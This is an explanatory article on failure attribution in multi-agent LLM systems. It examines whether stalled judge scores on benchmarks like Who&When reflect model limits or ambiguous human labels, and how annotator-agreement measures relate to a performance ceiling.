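# When Models Share a Performance Ceiling: Ambiguous Labels or Model Limits in Failure Attribution

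## What is a shared performance ceiling in failure attribution?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code, and using the results to decide what to do next. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the work, often with one planning and others searching, coding or checking. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven such systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert readers, and noted that the gains of multi-agent systems over a single agent are often minimal. To repair a system, a developer has to find where a failed run went wrong. This requires reading the trajectory, the step-by-step record of messages, actions and tool results, which can be more than a hundred steps long.

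Failure attribution is the task of naming the agent or step responsible for a failed run. Because reading through a run is slow, researchers have tried giving the task to a language model, called a judge. They test judges on a benchmark, a set of failed runs that human annotators have already examined. The answer the annotators settle on for each run is the reference label, which many papers call the ground truth. A judge's accuracy is the share of runs on which its answer matches the label. Step accuracy requires the exact step, while agent accuracy is more forgiving because it requires only the right agent, who may act many times in a run.

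On failure attribution benchmarks, different models often get similar scores, and stronger models do little better. This shared plateau reflects only the models people have tried so far. It may be well below the performance ceiling, which is the highest score any predictor could expect against the existing labels. Researchers disagree about whether the low scores come from weak models or unreliable labels, and the answer affects whether they should improve the judge models or fix the benchmark.

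### An invented example

Suppose a user asks a team of four agents what two nights at a hotel will cost. In step 1, the planner tells the searcher to get the hotel price, without saying for how many nights. In step 2, the searcher, which can also see the user's question, opens the hotel's page, finds a rate of $140 a night, and reports $140 as the total for two nights. In step 3, the checker approves the figure. In step 4, the writer gives the user $140 as the answer, when the correct total is $280.

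One reader of this trajectory blames the searcher, because it had both the nightly rate and the user's question and still reported a false total, while the planner had only been vague. Another blames the planner, because "get the hotel price" makes this mistake likely, and asking for the total over two nights would probably have produced the right sum. A third blames the checker, because the team has a checker to catch searchers' frequent mistakes, and the run could still have been corrected until the checker let the figure through.

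All three read the log correctly and agree on every event in it, but they differ on what counts as a mistake and on who was responsible for preventing this one.

### Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed automated failure attribution as a research problem and built its first benchmark, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled the team to suit the task, and the logs are five to ten steps long. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and the longest of those logs has 130 steps. All the tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of questions that require web searches and other tools to answer.

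Their definition of the responsible step depends on what would have happened otherwise. Write τ for a trajectory, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now take the action of agent i at step t, put a correct action in its place and let the run continue from there. Call the new trajectory τ′(i, t). The pair (i, t) is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′(i, t)) = 0,

in other words, if that one correction turns the failure into a success. A run may contain several decisive errors. If C(τ) is the set of them, the reference label is the earliest:

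(i\*, t\*) = the pair (i, t) in C(τ) with the smallest t.

For the hotel run this gets a reader part of the way. Correcting the searcher's total would rescue the run, and so, very likely, would a checker that sent the figure back. The searcher acted before the checker, so the rule clears the checker. The planner is harder. A clearer instruction would probably have rescued the run too, and step 1 comes before step 2, but the definition covers only incorrect actions, and the readers disagree about whether a vague instruction is incorrect. Taking the earliest error puts the errors in order without settling what an error is. (Other benchmarks use other rules, including one from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, that would convict the checker.)

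The annotators worked from logs, so they also had to imagine how the corrected run would have gone. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *DoVer* that such an attribution remains an untested hypothesis until someone makes the correction and reruns the system.

Labelling took three rounds. The annotators first worked separately from the same written guideline and marked the answers they were unsure about. They then discussed the uncertain cases and voted on them. In the last round, they checked one another's labels to keep to a common standard. They had marked between 15% and 30% of their annotations as uncertain, and their initial disagreement averaged about 20%. Each run's final label named one agent and one step, whether the annotators had been sure or had needed a vote.

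Zhang and colleagues tested three methods in which a judge read the whole log at once, went through it step by step and stopped at the first step it considered wrong, or repeatedly chose the half more likely to contain the error until one step remained. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. In the most favourable settings, step accuracy reached about 25.5% on the short CaptainAgent logs but only 8.77% on the Magentic-One logs. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not reach a usable level either. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues wrote that the accuracy of such models on this task is generally below 10%.

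By October 2026, five strong commercial models had reached step accuracies between 43% and 52% on the CaptainAgent runs, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 plateau was therefore not a ceiling, since these later models scored far above it against the same labels. The newer cluster of scores may or may not be a ceiling. Its percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 runs, and if that is the size, the best and worst of the five models differ by only six runs.

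Methods with equal scores can also be right on different runs. On AFTraj, another failure-attribution benchmark, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) compared GPT-4.1, which had access to every turn so far, with a simple classifier that used only the words of the current turn. Each was right on 82 of 163 failed runs (50.3%), but they were right on the same run only 36 times. If their successes had been independent, the overlap would have been about 41. At least one of the two matched the label on 128 runs, and another method in the same comparison reached 62.0% alone, so the labels did not impose a limit of 50.3%. Testing for a ceiling therefore requires checking which runs the judges miss, as well as how many.

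### Four explanations of a plateau

On the project page for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues interpret language models' low scores as evidence of fundamental limitations in how the models find and reason about errors in long histories. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues nearly the opposite, that the models looked weak because the benchmarks accepted only one answer. At least four explanations are possible between these positions, and they lead to different predictions.

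The simplest explanation is label error, where a right answer exists but the annotators wrote down a different one. In the hotel run, a label naming the writer would be an error, since a correction at step 2 already rescues the run and comes earlier. A judge that correctly named the searcher would then lose a point. If errors like this hold the scores down, good judges should tend to agree with one another on a step other than the labelled one, and fresh annotators should mostly side with them. Correcting the labels should also raise strong judges' scores more than weak judges' scores. Who&When shows some sign of such errors. Ma and colleagues rechecked 29 of its GAIA cases and found no clear error at the labelled step in seven. They attributed this to differences of interpretation, however, so some of the seven may not be label errors in the strict sense.

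When a label is ambiguous, a second look may not help, because more than one label is defensible given the evidence and the definition. The hotel run, as it stands, is ambiguous in this way. Careful annotators would probably still disagree after comparing notes, and the judges' answers would probably fall on the same few steps as the annotators' answers. A score that accepts any defensible step should be well above one that accepts only the label. An example from In and colleagues is a run where one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another thinks it acceptable to begin by writing code, so the two place the failure at different steps. Ma and colleagues found a real counterpart to the vague planner and the careless searcher in a Magentic-One run. The coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something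 unrelated instead of reporting the problem.

In and colleagues also report that models do well once the benchmark accepts several answers. I don't think this settles the matter, because a judge that samples several answers and can match any of several steps has more chances to be marked correct.

Information missing from the log can look like ambiguity. The logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. Suppose the hotel checker was told to check only the spelling. Then it did its job and shouldn't be blamed. If it was told to compare every figure with the source, there is a stronger case for blaming it. A reader who sees only the approval cannot tell which instructions it had. A fuller log should resolve this uncertainty, unlike true ambiguity, so people should agree more and judges should score higher once they have it. Chen and colleagues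 estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the 184 failures in Who&When from these logs. On their own benchmark, TraceElephant, a judge with the full record named the labelled step 30% of the time, while the same judge did so 17% of the time without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. The drop is large, but 30% is still low, and missing inputs cannot explain the remaining errors.

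The remaining explanation is that the models share a weakness. Language models learn from similar text by similar methods, so they might all fail to follow a long log, or all pick the most noticeable error. If the hotel planner had clearly asked for the two-night total and every annotator had named the searcher, judges that all blamed the writer because the wrong answer finally appears there would be wrong. If a shared weakness is the cause, people should agree on the answer and a rerun with the corrected step should confirm it, while the models keep missing it. A better method should then raise the scores without any change to the labels.

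Zheng and colleagues offer evidence of this kind. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to identify the failing step in Who&When. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the best prompting method reached 14.3% on the CaptainAgent runs and the probe reached 47.6%. They conclude that the model contains information about the failing step that it does not express in its answer. This seems plausible, but the probe was trained on reference labels from other runs, so it could have learned regularities in the labelling as well as signs of the errors themselves. Such regularities can be highly predictive. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the failed runs they examined.

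Models may also share a failure because they share a prompt. When Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the whole log at once, they asked which agent was directly responsible for the wrong solution and at which step that agent first made a mistake. They told the judge to pick an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, and they did not mention testing whether the run would succeed if an action were replaced. Every model that received this prompt was therefore answering a slightly different question from the one the annotators answered.

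Several of these explanations can hold at once, even for a single run. Ma and colleagues considered the label uncertain in 14 of their 29 cases. Besides the seven without a clear error at the labelled step, they counted five in which poor coordination made it unclear which agent was to blame, and nine in which the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible errors. These counts add up to 21, so some cases had more than one reason for doubt. GPT-5 matched the label in 7% of the 14 uncertain cases and 53% of the other 15, where Ma and colleagues trusted the label. The samples are very small, but this is roughly what one would expect if doubtful labels and weak judging were both lowering the score.

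## How reliable are the human labels?

Ma and colleagues found their doubtful labels by rereading cases one at a time, which is slow and depends on the judgment of whoever rereads them. Benchmark builders more often have two or more people label the same runs independently, then count how often their labels match. Low agreement would suggest that many runs have no single right answer, so agreement is worth checking when several models stall at similar scores. Published agreement on which step was responsible for a failure ranges from about 40% to above 90%. Some of that spread reflects differences in difficulty, but much of it comes from how each team collected its labels and computed agreement.

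### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who label at random will sometimes match. If each answers a yes/no question by tossing a coin, they agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of cases on which the annotators agreed. P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each kept to their usual mix of answers but gave them without reading the run. It equals the product of the two annotators' shares for each possible answer, summed over all answers. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

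Suppose two annotators read 100 transcripts and say for each whether the planner was at fault. Both say yes 40 times and both say no 45 times. The first annotator alone says yes 9 times, and the second alone 6 times. They agree on 85 transcripts. The first said yes to 49 in all and the second to 46, so

P_e = 0.49 × 0.46 + 0.51 × 0.54 = 0.501

κ = (0.85 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) = 0.70

Now take another 100 transcripts in which planners are rarely to blame, and leave the disagreements exactly as they were.

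| Planner at fault | Both yes | Both no | First only | Second only | Raw agreement | P_e | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often | 40 | 45 | 9 | 6 | 85% | 0.501 | 0.70 |
| Rarely | 5 | 80 | 9 | 6 | 85% | 0.781 | 0.32 |

Raw agreement is the same, but kappa has more than halved because of the prevalence effect. When nearly every answer is no, two annotators would agree 78% of the time by chance, which leaves little room for agreement above chance.

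The lower kappa in the second set reflects a real difference, even though the annotators disagreed 15 times in both sets. In the first set, at least one annotator blamed the planner in 55 transcripts, and both did in 40 of them. In the second set, at least one did in 20 transcripts, and both did in 5. The second set's labels are therefore much worse for finding planner faults, although they are equally good if only the overall share of matching answers matters. A benchmark that reports the four counts lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

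The effect appears in real data from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Pairs of annotators judged whether each run had completed its task. They agreed on 98.6% of runs by the agent OpenCUA-72B, with a kappa of 0.86. On runs by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, agreement was slightly lower, at 97.7%, but kappa was higher, at 0.88. Solving the formula for P_e gives chance agreement of about 90% for OpenCUA and 81% for Qwen. We would expect these values if OpenCUA completed about one task in twenty and Qwen about one in ten.

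### Several annotators, and step numbers

Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators. Suppose n people label each run, and n_ij of them put run i in category j. Agreement on run i is the share of annotator pairs who chose the same category:

P_i = Σ_j n_ij (n_ij − 1) / (n(n − 1))

P_o is then the average of P_i over all runs. P_e is Σ_j p_j², where p_j is the share of all labels that fall in category j. The formula for kappa does not change. With three annotators, P_i can only be 1 (all three match), 1/3 (two match) or 0 (none match).

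Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead, and it also copes with runs that some annotators skipped:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between two labels that different people gave to the same run. D_e is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Whoever computes alpha has to choose the distance. For agents' names, the obvious choice is 0 if the names match and 1 if they don't. For step numbers, they could use the same rule or the squared difference, which treats steps 12 and 13 as nearly the same answer and steps 12 and 90 as very different ones.

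The choice of distance can change which annotators appear more reliable. For example, two annotators might label five long runs (12, 13), (40, 40), (71, 70), (95, 96) and (120, 120). They match exactly on two runs and are one step apart on the rest. Their alpha is 0.37 with the 0-or-1 distance and more than 0.99 with the squared distance. A second pair might label the runs (12, 90), (40, 40), (70, 70), (95, 95) and (120, 120). They match exactly on four runs but are 78 steps apart on the other. Their alpha is 0.78 with the 0-or-1 distance and 0.53 with the squared distance. The first pair's labels would be more useful to a developer who wants to know roughly where to look in the log, while the second pair's would be better for a benchmark that scores exact steps.

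The squared distance also causes a problem when runs differ a lot in length. The expected disagreement, D_e, compares step 12 of one run with step 120 of another, although the two numbers have no common scale. Very long runs make D_e large, so alpha looks good almost regardless of how well the annotators agreed within each run.

Correcting for chance changes little with the 0-or-1 distance, because two random guesses seldom land on the same step of a long run. A kappa of 0.7 on exact steps therefore means that people matched about 70% of the time, compared with about 85% for the same kappa on a yes/no question with evenly split answers.

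Papers often describe these numbers in words, usually following the scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. In it, Landis and Koch (1977) called 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect, though they admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff advises relying on labels only if their alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. An alpha of 0.64 is therefore too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard, although Landis and Koch's scale calls it "substantial".

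### What annotators of failed runs achieve

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of annotator disagreement. The benchmark contains 1,140 failed runs, with an average of 156 steps. The annotators were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science, who first practised on 100 runs. For each run, an annotator read the task, the whole log and the official verdict, then submitted the role and step they considered responsible and a written reason. This typically took 30 to 40 minutes. A language model summarised what happened where to help annotators navigate the log, and was instructed to leave out causes.

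Of the 1,041 runs in the main stage, 747 received one annotation, 286 received two and eight received three, which gives 310 pairs of annotations to compare. Before anyone tried to resolve the differences, annotators named the same role in 66.1% of the pairs and the same step in 40.3%.

Near misses account for few of the disagreements. Among the 185 pairs that chose different steps, only 31 were within five steps of each other, and 38.1% of all 310 pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Two annotators picked the same step 59.0% of the time when they blamed the same role, but 3.8% of the time when they blamed different roles. The median gap when they blamed different roles was 42 steps. These annotators therefore mostly disagreed about why the failure happened, rather than about exactly where a mistake began.

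Two experts then settled the disagreements by going back to the logs and the written reasons. A final check of all 1,200 runs under review removed 60 for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence.

The 66.1% agreement on roles somewhat overstates the annotators' reliability, because most of the labels fall on a few roles. One of the benchmark's five sources has only two roles, and 82% of its final labels are for the same one. If the runs with several readers resemble the benchmark as a whole, chance alone would produce roughly 30% agreement on the role, and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be near 0.5. For steps, kappa would be close to the raw agreement of 0.40. Agreement is still higher for roles than for steps after this correction, but the gap is smaller than in the raw percentages.

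Several other teams have measured agreement on something close to the responsible step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the first false step in written solutions to hard physics questions. The task has the same form, although the solutions are not agent runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrajErrBench, a benchmark built from customer-service runs (τ²-Bench) and software-engineering runs (SWE-Bench Pro). *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) and *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also study coding agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRAVERSE, a benchmark covering coding, computer use and science, and *CUADebug* (2026) covers agents that work through a computer's screen.

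| Source | Agreement on the step | Agreement on easier questions | How the team got the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 40.3% | 66.1% (role) | Separate readings, before resolution |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 43.4%; 64.3% within one step | 93.0% (final answer correct); 85.9% (any error) | Six annotators, 18 solutions |
| Chen and colleagues | α = 0.64 | α = 0.72 (agent) | Three annotators, first round |
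| Qi and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | κ = 0.674 | | Three annotators who saw three models' answers; 24 runs dropped first |
| Li and colleagues | κ = 0.73 | | Paper's authors, random 15% of runs |
| Rahman and colleagues | κ = 0.73 | κ = 0.77 (any mistake) | Two annotators per run |
| *CUADebug* | 85.8% | 94.6% (broad error type) | Before adjudication |
| Qi and colleagues, τ²-Bench | κ = 0.91 | | Three annotators who saw three models' answers |

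Zhao and colleagues report kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 across their main labels for two annotators who both started from the same model-written draft.

Chen and colleagues report an alpha of 0.64, which is hard to interpret because they do not name the distance they used. If they used the 0-or-1 distance, their annotators chose the same step in a little under two thirds of cases, but with the squared difference, the annotators may have agreed on the exact step far less often.

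### Why the figures differ

Wherever a team asked questions at two levels of detail, people agreed more on the coarser one. The physics annotators nearly always agreed on whether the final answer was right, usually on whether the solution contained an error, and less than half the time on where the first error was. Models also agree less on finer questions. When Rahman and colleagues had two language models sort known mistakes into types, kappa was 0.66 for ten broad families and 0.30 for the fine categories within them.

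Exact step labels can also be more precise than a reader needs. One run in LongRCA closely resembles the hotel example. An accommodation agent recorded nightly prices as totals for two nights, and several later checks failed to catch it. The agent made this mistake for five properties in a single output, which the log stores as steps 73 to 77. The reference label is step 73, but the property the team eventually booked is in step 74. An annotator who chose step 74 would have understood the failure and still been counted as disagreeing with the label.

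Agreement also tends to be lower on longer runs. In TrajErrBench, the customer-service runs average 29 steps and the software-engineering runs 120, and agreement is much lower on the software-engineering runs. LongRCA has the longest runs in the table and the lowest agreement. In Who&When, where the median log has only 10 steps, annotators began with about 20% disagreement. But short records evidently do not guarantee agreement when the content is difficult. Yeadon and colleagues put the chance of two random guesses hitting the same step in their physics solutions at 15.1%, which corresponds to around seven steps per solution, and their annotators still agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time.

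A third source of variation is the definition of the error to be labelled. The physics team asked annotators for the first false step rather than the step most responsible for the outcome, to spare them a second, less reliable judgement about causes. People still disagreed about what counted as false, and the largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where the solver tries an approach, finds that it fails and moves on. The team eventually ruled that trying and dropping an approach is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is.

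The failure in an agent run can be placed at several different steps. Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had reached the first point by step 7, the second by about step 12, and the third by about step 16. Two careful annotators who had different points in mind would often choose steps several apart, even if they agreed on everything that happened.

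*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares its own labels with those of Who&When on 88 runs. It labels each run's origin, the earliest step where the run's state went off course in a way that led to the failure. An origin at or before the Who&When step is compatible with both definitions, so the study counts only a later origin as a real conflict.

Detailed rules can raise agreement by taking such choices away from the annotators. Li and colleagues traced backwards from the failing test, asking at each point which earlier decision had led there, until they reached a step with no error before it. They had a reference solution, could enter the agent's environment, and marked ambiguous steps as incorrect by default. Each annotator also labelled all the runs for a given task, and so came to know the task well. Some of these measures should make the labels more accurate, especially being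 able to check things in the environment. But the default for ambiguous steps makes annotators agree without giving them better grounds for the label.

Reading long logs takes a lot of time, so several teams have a language model annotate them first. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft each annotation, with evidence. Two people then reviewed the run separately and settled the labels, but the draft could have influenced them both.

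Showing annotators a model's draft could make them agree much more often without making them any better at the task. Suppose two annotators working alone would name the same step in 40% of runs, and each would match the draft equally often. If both see the draft and each independently accepts it without much thought in 80% of runs, both accept it in 64% of runs and therefore agree. In the remaining 36%, they agree 40% of the time, as before, which brings total agreement to about 78%. Nobody knows how often the real annotators deferred in this way, and a good draft may also have pointed them to evidence they would have missed.

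Qi and colleagues showed their annotators answers from three models that had seen details of the failure, such as which tests failed. To check whether these answers unduly influenced the annotators, they counted how often each model's answer matched the final label. The rates ranged from 53.2% to 76.8% on the customer-service runs and from 31.4% to 55.8% on the software-engineering runs, and they concluded that no single model consistently determined the labels. The three models together still might have, and the share of labels that matched none of them would be a more informative measure.

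The scores offer some reassurance that the drafts did not strongly bias the labels towards the habits of the three models that wrote them. When those models were later tested on the benchmark as judges, without the failure details, they averaged 46.4% on the customer-service runs. Four other models that had played no part in the labelling averaged 45.1%. A strong bias would probably have produced a bigger gap.

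In an earlier exercise by the same team, three annotators went through 50 failed runs from older benchmarks and decided which steps contained errors. Fleiss' kappa was 0.538. They then decided whether each non-critical error had later been repaired, had persisted or had never mattered, and kappa was 0.378. Picking the critical step requires both kinds of judgement, so it is a little surprising that agreement on that step reached 0.91 in TrajErrBench. The runs were different, and the TrajErrBench annotators had the failure details as well as the models' answers, so the comparison does not show which of these explains the higher agreement.

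The kappa of 0.674 for software-engineering runs also leaves out the runs on which annotators disagreed most. Qi and colleagues initially had three annotators label each of 110 runs. In 24 of them, no two annotators chose the same step. The team removed those runs and computed agreement on the remaining 86, where at least two annotators matched by construction. Pairwise agreement on the 86 was 66.7%. (Kappa cannot exceed the raw agreement behind it, so the two figures must rest on slightly different calculations.) Including the 24 runs lowers pairwise agreement to about 52%. Leaving them out is reasonable for a benchmark that needs one answer per run, but 52% is a better measure of how well people can do the task, and it is not very far from LongRCA's 40%.

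Discussion can hide disagreement even more thoroughly. Chen and colleagues computed alpha on first-round labels, then discussed the uncertain cases until all three annotators accepted one answer. Agreement on the final labels is therefore 100%, but this doesn't show whether three other people would have chosen the same ones. Agreement can't be computed for *SearchAuditor* (2026), a benchmark of failed search agents, because four annotators divided the cases among themselves and only one read each case. That annotator checked error regions that a model had proposed. The labels do include a span of acceptable steps around the critical one, so a neighbouring step isn't counted as a miss.

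Unaided people reading long or difficult records seem to agree on the exact step about half the time. The figures above 70% mostly come with shorter runs, stricter rules, more information or a shared draft. *CUADebug* may be the best candidate for an exception. Its annotators were briefed on the difference between a late symptom and the earliest cause, had screenshots and recordings of each run, and matched on 85.8% of steps before adjudication. The best score a model could get has to be calculated separately from these figures.

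### Agreement is not correctness

Annotators can agree perfectly and still be wrong. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for valid labels, since two annotators may share the same mistaken belief. For example, if a guideline said to blame whichever agent delivered the wrong answer, every annotator would name the writer in the hotel run. Kappa over many such runs would be 1, but the labels would be wrong by the definition in Who&When. Annotators who wrote the guideline, as in *CodeTracer*, are especially likely to share assumptions that an outsider would question.

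In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) examined the rule of thumb that a kappa of 0.8 makes data fit for use. They simulated different kinds of annotator error and trained classifiers on the results. Random errors did fairly little harm, even when kappa was low. Consistent errors, such as an annotator overusing one label, did more. A classifier can learn these as easily as the real pattern, and its score is then inflated because the test labels contain the same errors. This could happen even at a kappa of 0.8. In failure attribution, if annotators tended to blame the most conspicuous error, any judge with the same tendency would get an inflated score.

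*LongRCA Bench* includes a test of how much annotator disagreement affects the comparison of attribution methods. For each of the 294 runs with several annotations, Zhang, Feng and colleagues picked one person's label at random, then scored six methods against the selected labels. They repeated this 10,000 times. Their own method ranked first on exact steps every time, with an average score of 23.5%, compared with 21.8% against the final labels. So the same method can consistently rank first even when annotators disagree on most steps, at least when it leads by about five percentage points. A much smaller lead might not hold up. Every draw came from the same pool of annotators, so a mistake they all made would be present in all 10,000. The team says that neither agreement nor this test estimates how accurate the final labels are.

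### The dispute over TRAIL

TRAIL is a useful case because other researchers have found faults in its labels, even though its makers took considerable care and reported high agreement. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) covers 148 agent runs on web research and software tasks. Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging labelled every error they could find, 841 in total, rather than a single decisive step. Each label gives the error's location, type, supporting evidence and severity. The team measured agreement on a separate set of 63 runs.

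According to *MAADBench* (2026), one annotator spent an average of 35 minutes on each TRAIL run, and four rounds of verification took 20 minutes each, for a total of about 115 minutes of human work per run. The Who&When annotators spent a combined 27 minutes or so per run.

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, reviewed these labels while testing their own evaluation tool and described three problems. The first is that the labels are inconsistent about where an error occurred. TRAIL divides a run into spans, each a single activity such as a call to a language model or tool. In one run, the agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. In steps 4 and 5, the label puts the error on the tool's span, where the call failed. In steps 6 and 7, it puts the same error on the span of the model that wrote the call. A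 judge that applied either rule consistently would be marked wrong on half of these steps.

Their second complaint is that the error types overlap. TRAIL has one category for deviating from the task and another for doing something other than the task. In one run, the model skipped a search it was supposed to make and answered from memory, and that single act received both labels. They also found a case in which the annotator's written justification contradicts the text in the marked span. Of the three problems, only this one looks like plain label error. The other two come from rules that allow more than one answer.

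These examples do not show how many of the 841 labels have such problems. Madvil and colleagues work at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools, and they had to translate their tool's output into TRAIL's categories, so they had a particular reason to object to vague ones. But their tool had the best overall scores in their own comparison, so they were not excusing a poor result.

The scrolling error could have got through four rounds of verification because each label is defensible by itself, since the fault can reasonably be assigned to either the call or the tool that received it. The inconsistency appears only when someone compares the labels for different steps, and a verifier who checks them one at a time may never do this. Measuring agreement between annotators might not reveal it either, if none of them had a rule but they happened to choose the same span in most cases.

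Omissions are even harder to detect because there is no label to inspect. *AgentCompass* (2025), another tool for evaluating agent runs, used its TRAIL study partly to look for real errors that the annotators had missed. Until someone adds such errors to the answer key, a judge that reports one gets no credit and loses points on any metric that counts false alarms.

Such problems can also carry over between benchmarks. Rahman and colleagues drew their coding and computer-use runs partly from TRAIL. They had two people locate the first mistake in every run afresh, which should catch many errors at that step. For the full set of step labels, they relied on checking and standardizing against the source datasets, so inconsistencies later in a run were more likely to remain.

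## Does human agreement cap a model's score?

Agreement between annotators does not cap a judge's score, though researchers often assume it does. Even if two people name the same step in only 40% of failed runs, a judge can score above 40% against their labels. People's answers vary, and a judge that always gives the most popular answer will match a person more often than another person does.

Suppose 60% of annotators would blame the searcher for the hotel failure, 30% the planner and 10% the checker. Two annotators picked at random would both blame the searcher 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), the planner 9% and the checker 1%, so they would agree 46% of the time. A judge that always names the searcher would match a random annotator 60% of the time. No other answer would do better, so disagreement does limit the judge's score, but the limit is higher than the annotators' agreement with each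 other.

### Systems that outscore the annotators

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the assumption. They searched the literature on language processing themselves and hired a professional search service. Several papers stated the assumption outright, including one that called agreement scores "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier", but none cited a source for it.

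The service also found six papers describing 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between their annotators. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median score was 0.836. These cases show that systems can beat annotator agreement, but not how often, because the service started with about 100 papers and dropped those in which agreement was higher than the system's score.

Some of the comparisons are also imprecise. Researchers typically compare an agreement score such as kappa with a system's F1, which combines the share of correct items the system found with the share of its answers that were correct. The two scores nearly match when chance agreement is near zero, but otherwise kappa's correction for chance can make the annotators look worse. One of the six papers concerned lie detection in material from real trials, where the annotators' kappa was at most 0.20. Whether someone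 lied does not depend on what annotators think, so their agreement could not limit the score of a system judged against the facts.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided these problems by simulating both the annotators and the model. Each item was a single number, and annotators were more likely to say yes to higher numbers. Two simulated annotators both labelled 100 test items and split another 1,000 training items between them. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, then learned from the training labels. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators averaged an F1 of 0.58 and a kappa of 0.16 against each other, while the model averaged 0.67 and 0.35 against them. The training labels were noisy, but 1,000 of them were enough for the model to learn which answer was more likely for each item, and it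 then gave that answer every time.

They then varied how far the annotators' standards differed, how consistent each annotator was, whether the annotators used information the model lacked, and whether the model's own answers were partly random. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. Its lead grew as the annotators' standards moved apart, because it learned a compromise closer to each standard than the standards were to each other. In all eight combinations where it lost, it lacked information that the annotators used, and in seven of them its answers were also partly random. Models that judge long agent runs may well have both handicaps, so scores below human agreement would not be surprising.

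Language models that grade text can score slightly above human agreement. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the average kappa between people was 0.801 on 1,994 items, and the best of 54 model judges, Mixtral 8x22B, reached 0.813. GPT-4.5, a much more capable model, scored 0.806. Beating human agreement by such a small margin is therefore weak evidence of a judge's ability.

The comparison can also be unfair to people. Studies often score a judge against one label pooled from several raters, then compare the result with the agreement between individual raters, even though a pooled label is easier to match. In the hotel example, a random annotator matches another annotator 46% of the time but would match the favourite answer of a large panel 60% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) corrects for this on three software engineering benchmarks by holding out one rater and comparing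 the judge with that person. The best judges from the original studies then scored below the person overall. GPT-4-turbo had seemed to have an advantage on code summaries that raters disagreed about, but the same apparent advantage appeared when only people were compared.

Researchers also disagree about what a score above human agreement is worth. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) argues that a classifier that outperforms a reasonable model of a human may simply have learned noise in the dataset, and on this basis it declares a common dataset for detecting controversy exhausted. Richie and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, abandoning a useful dataset too early. Their example is SimLex-999, a collection of word-similarity judgements, whose makers gathered new data partly because models had reached the annotators' agreement on older collections. I think both worries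 are reasonable. A model can still get better at predicting people's answers after it passes their agreement, but some of what it learns may be their habits rather than the truth. Either way, it would be better to retire a dataset when models reach the ceiling than when they reach the agreement figure.

### How high the ceiling can be

Agreement does not fix the ceiling exactly, but it does give a range. For a particular run, let p_j be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator gives answer j. Two annotators who work independently match with probability Σ_j p_j². A judge that names answer j matches one annotator with probability p_j, so its best choice is the most popular answer, which succeeds with probability max p. Averaging over all runs gives the expected agreement A and the ceiling C:

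A = mean of Σ_j p_j²

C = mean of max p

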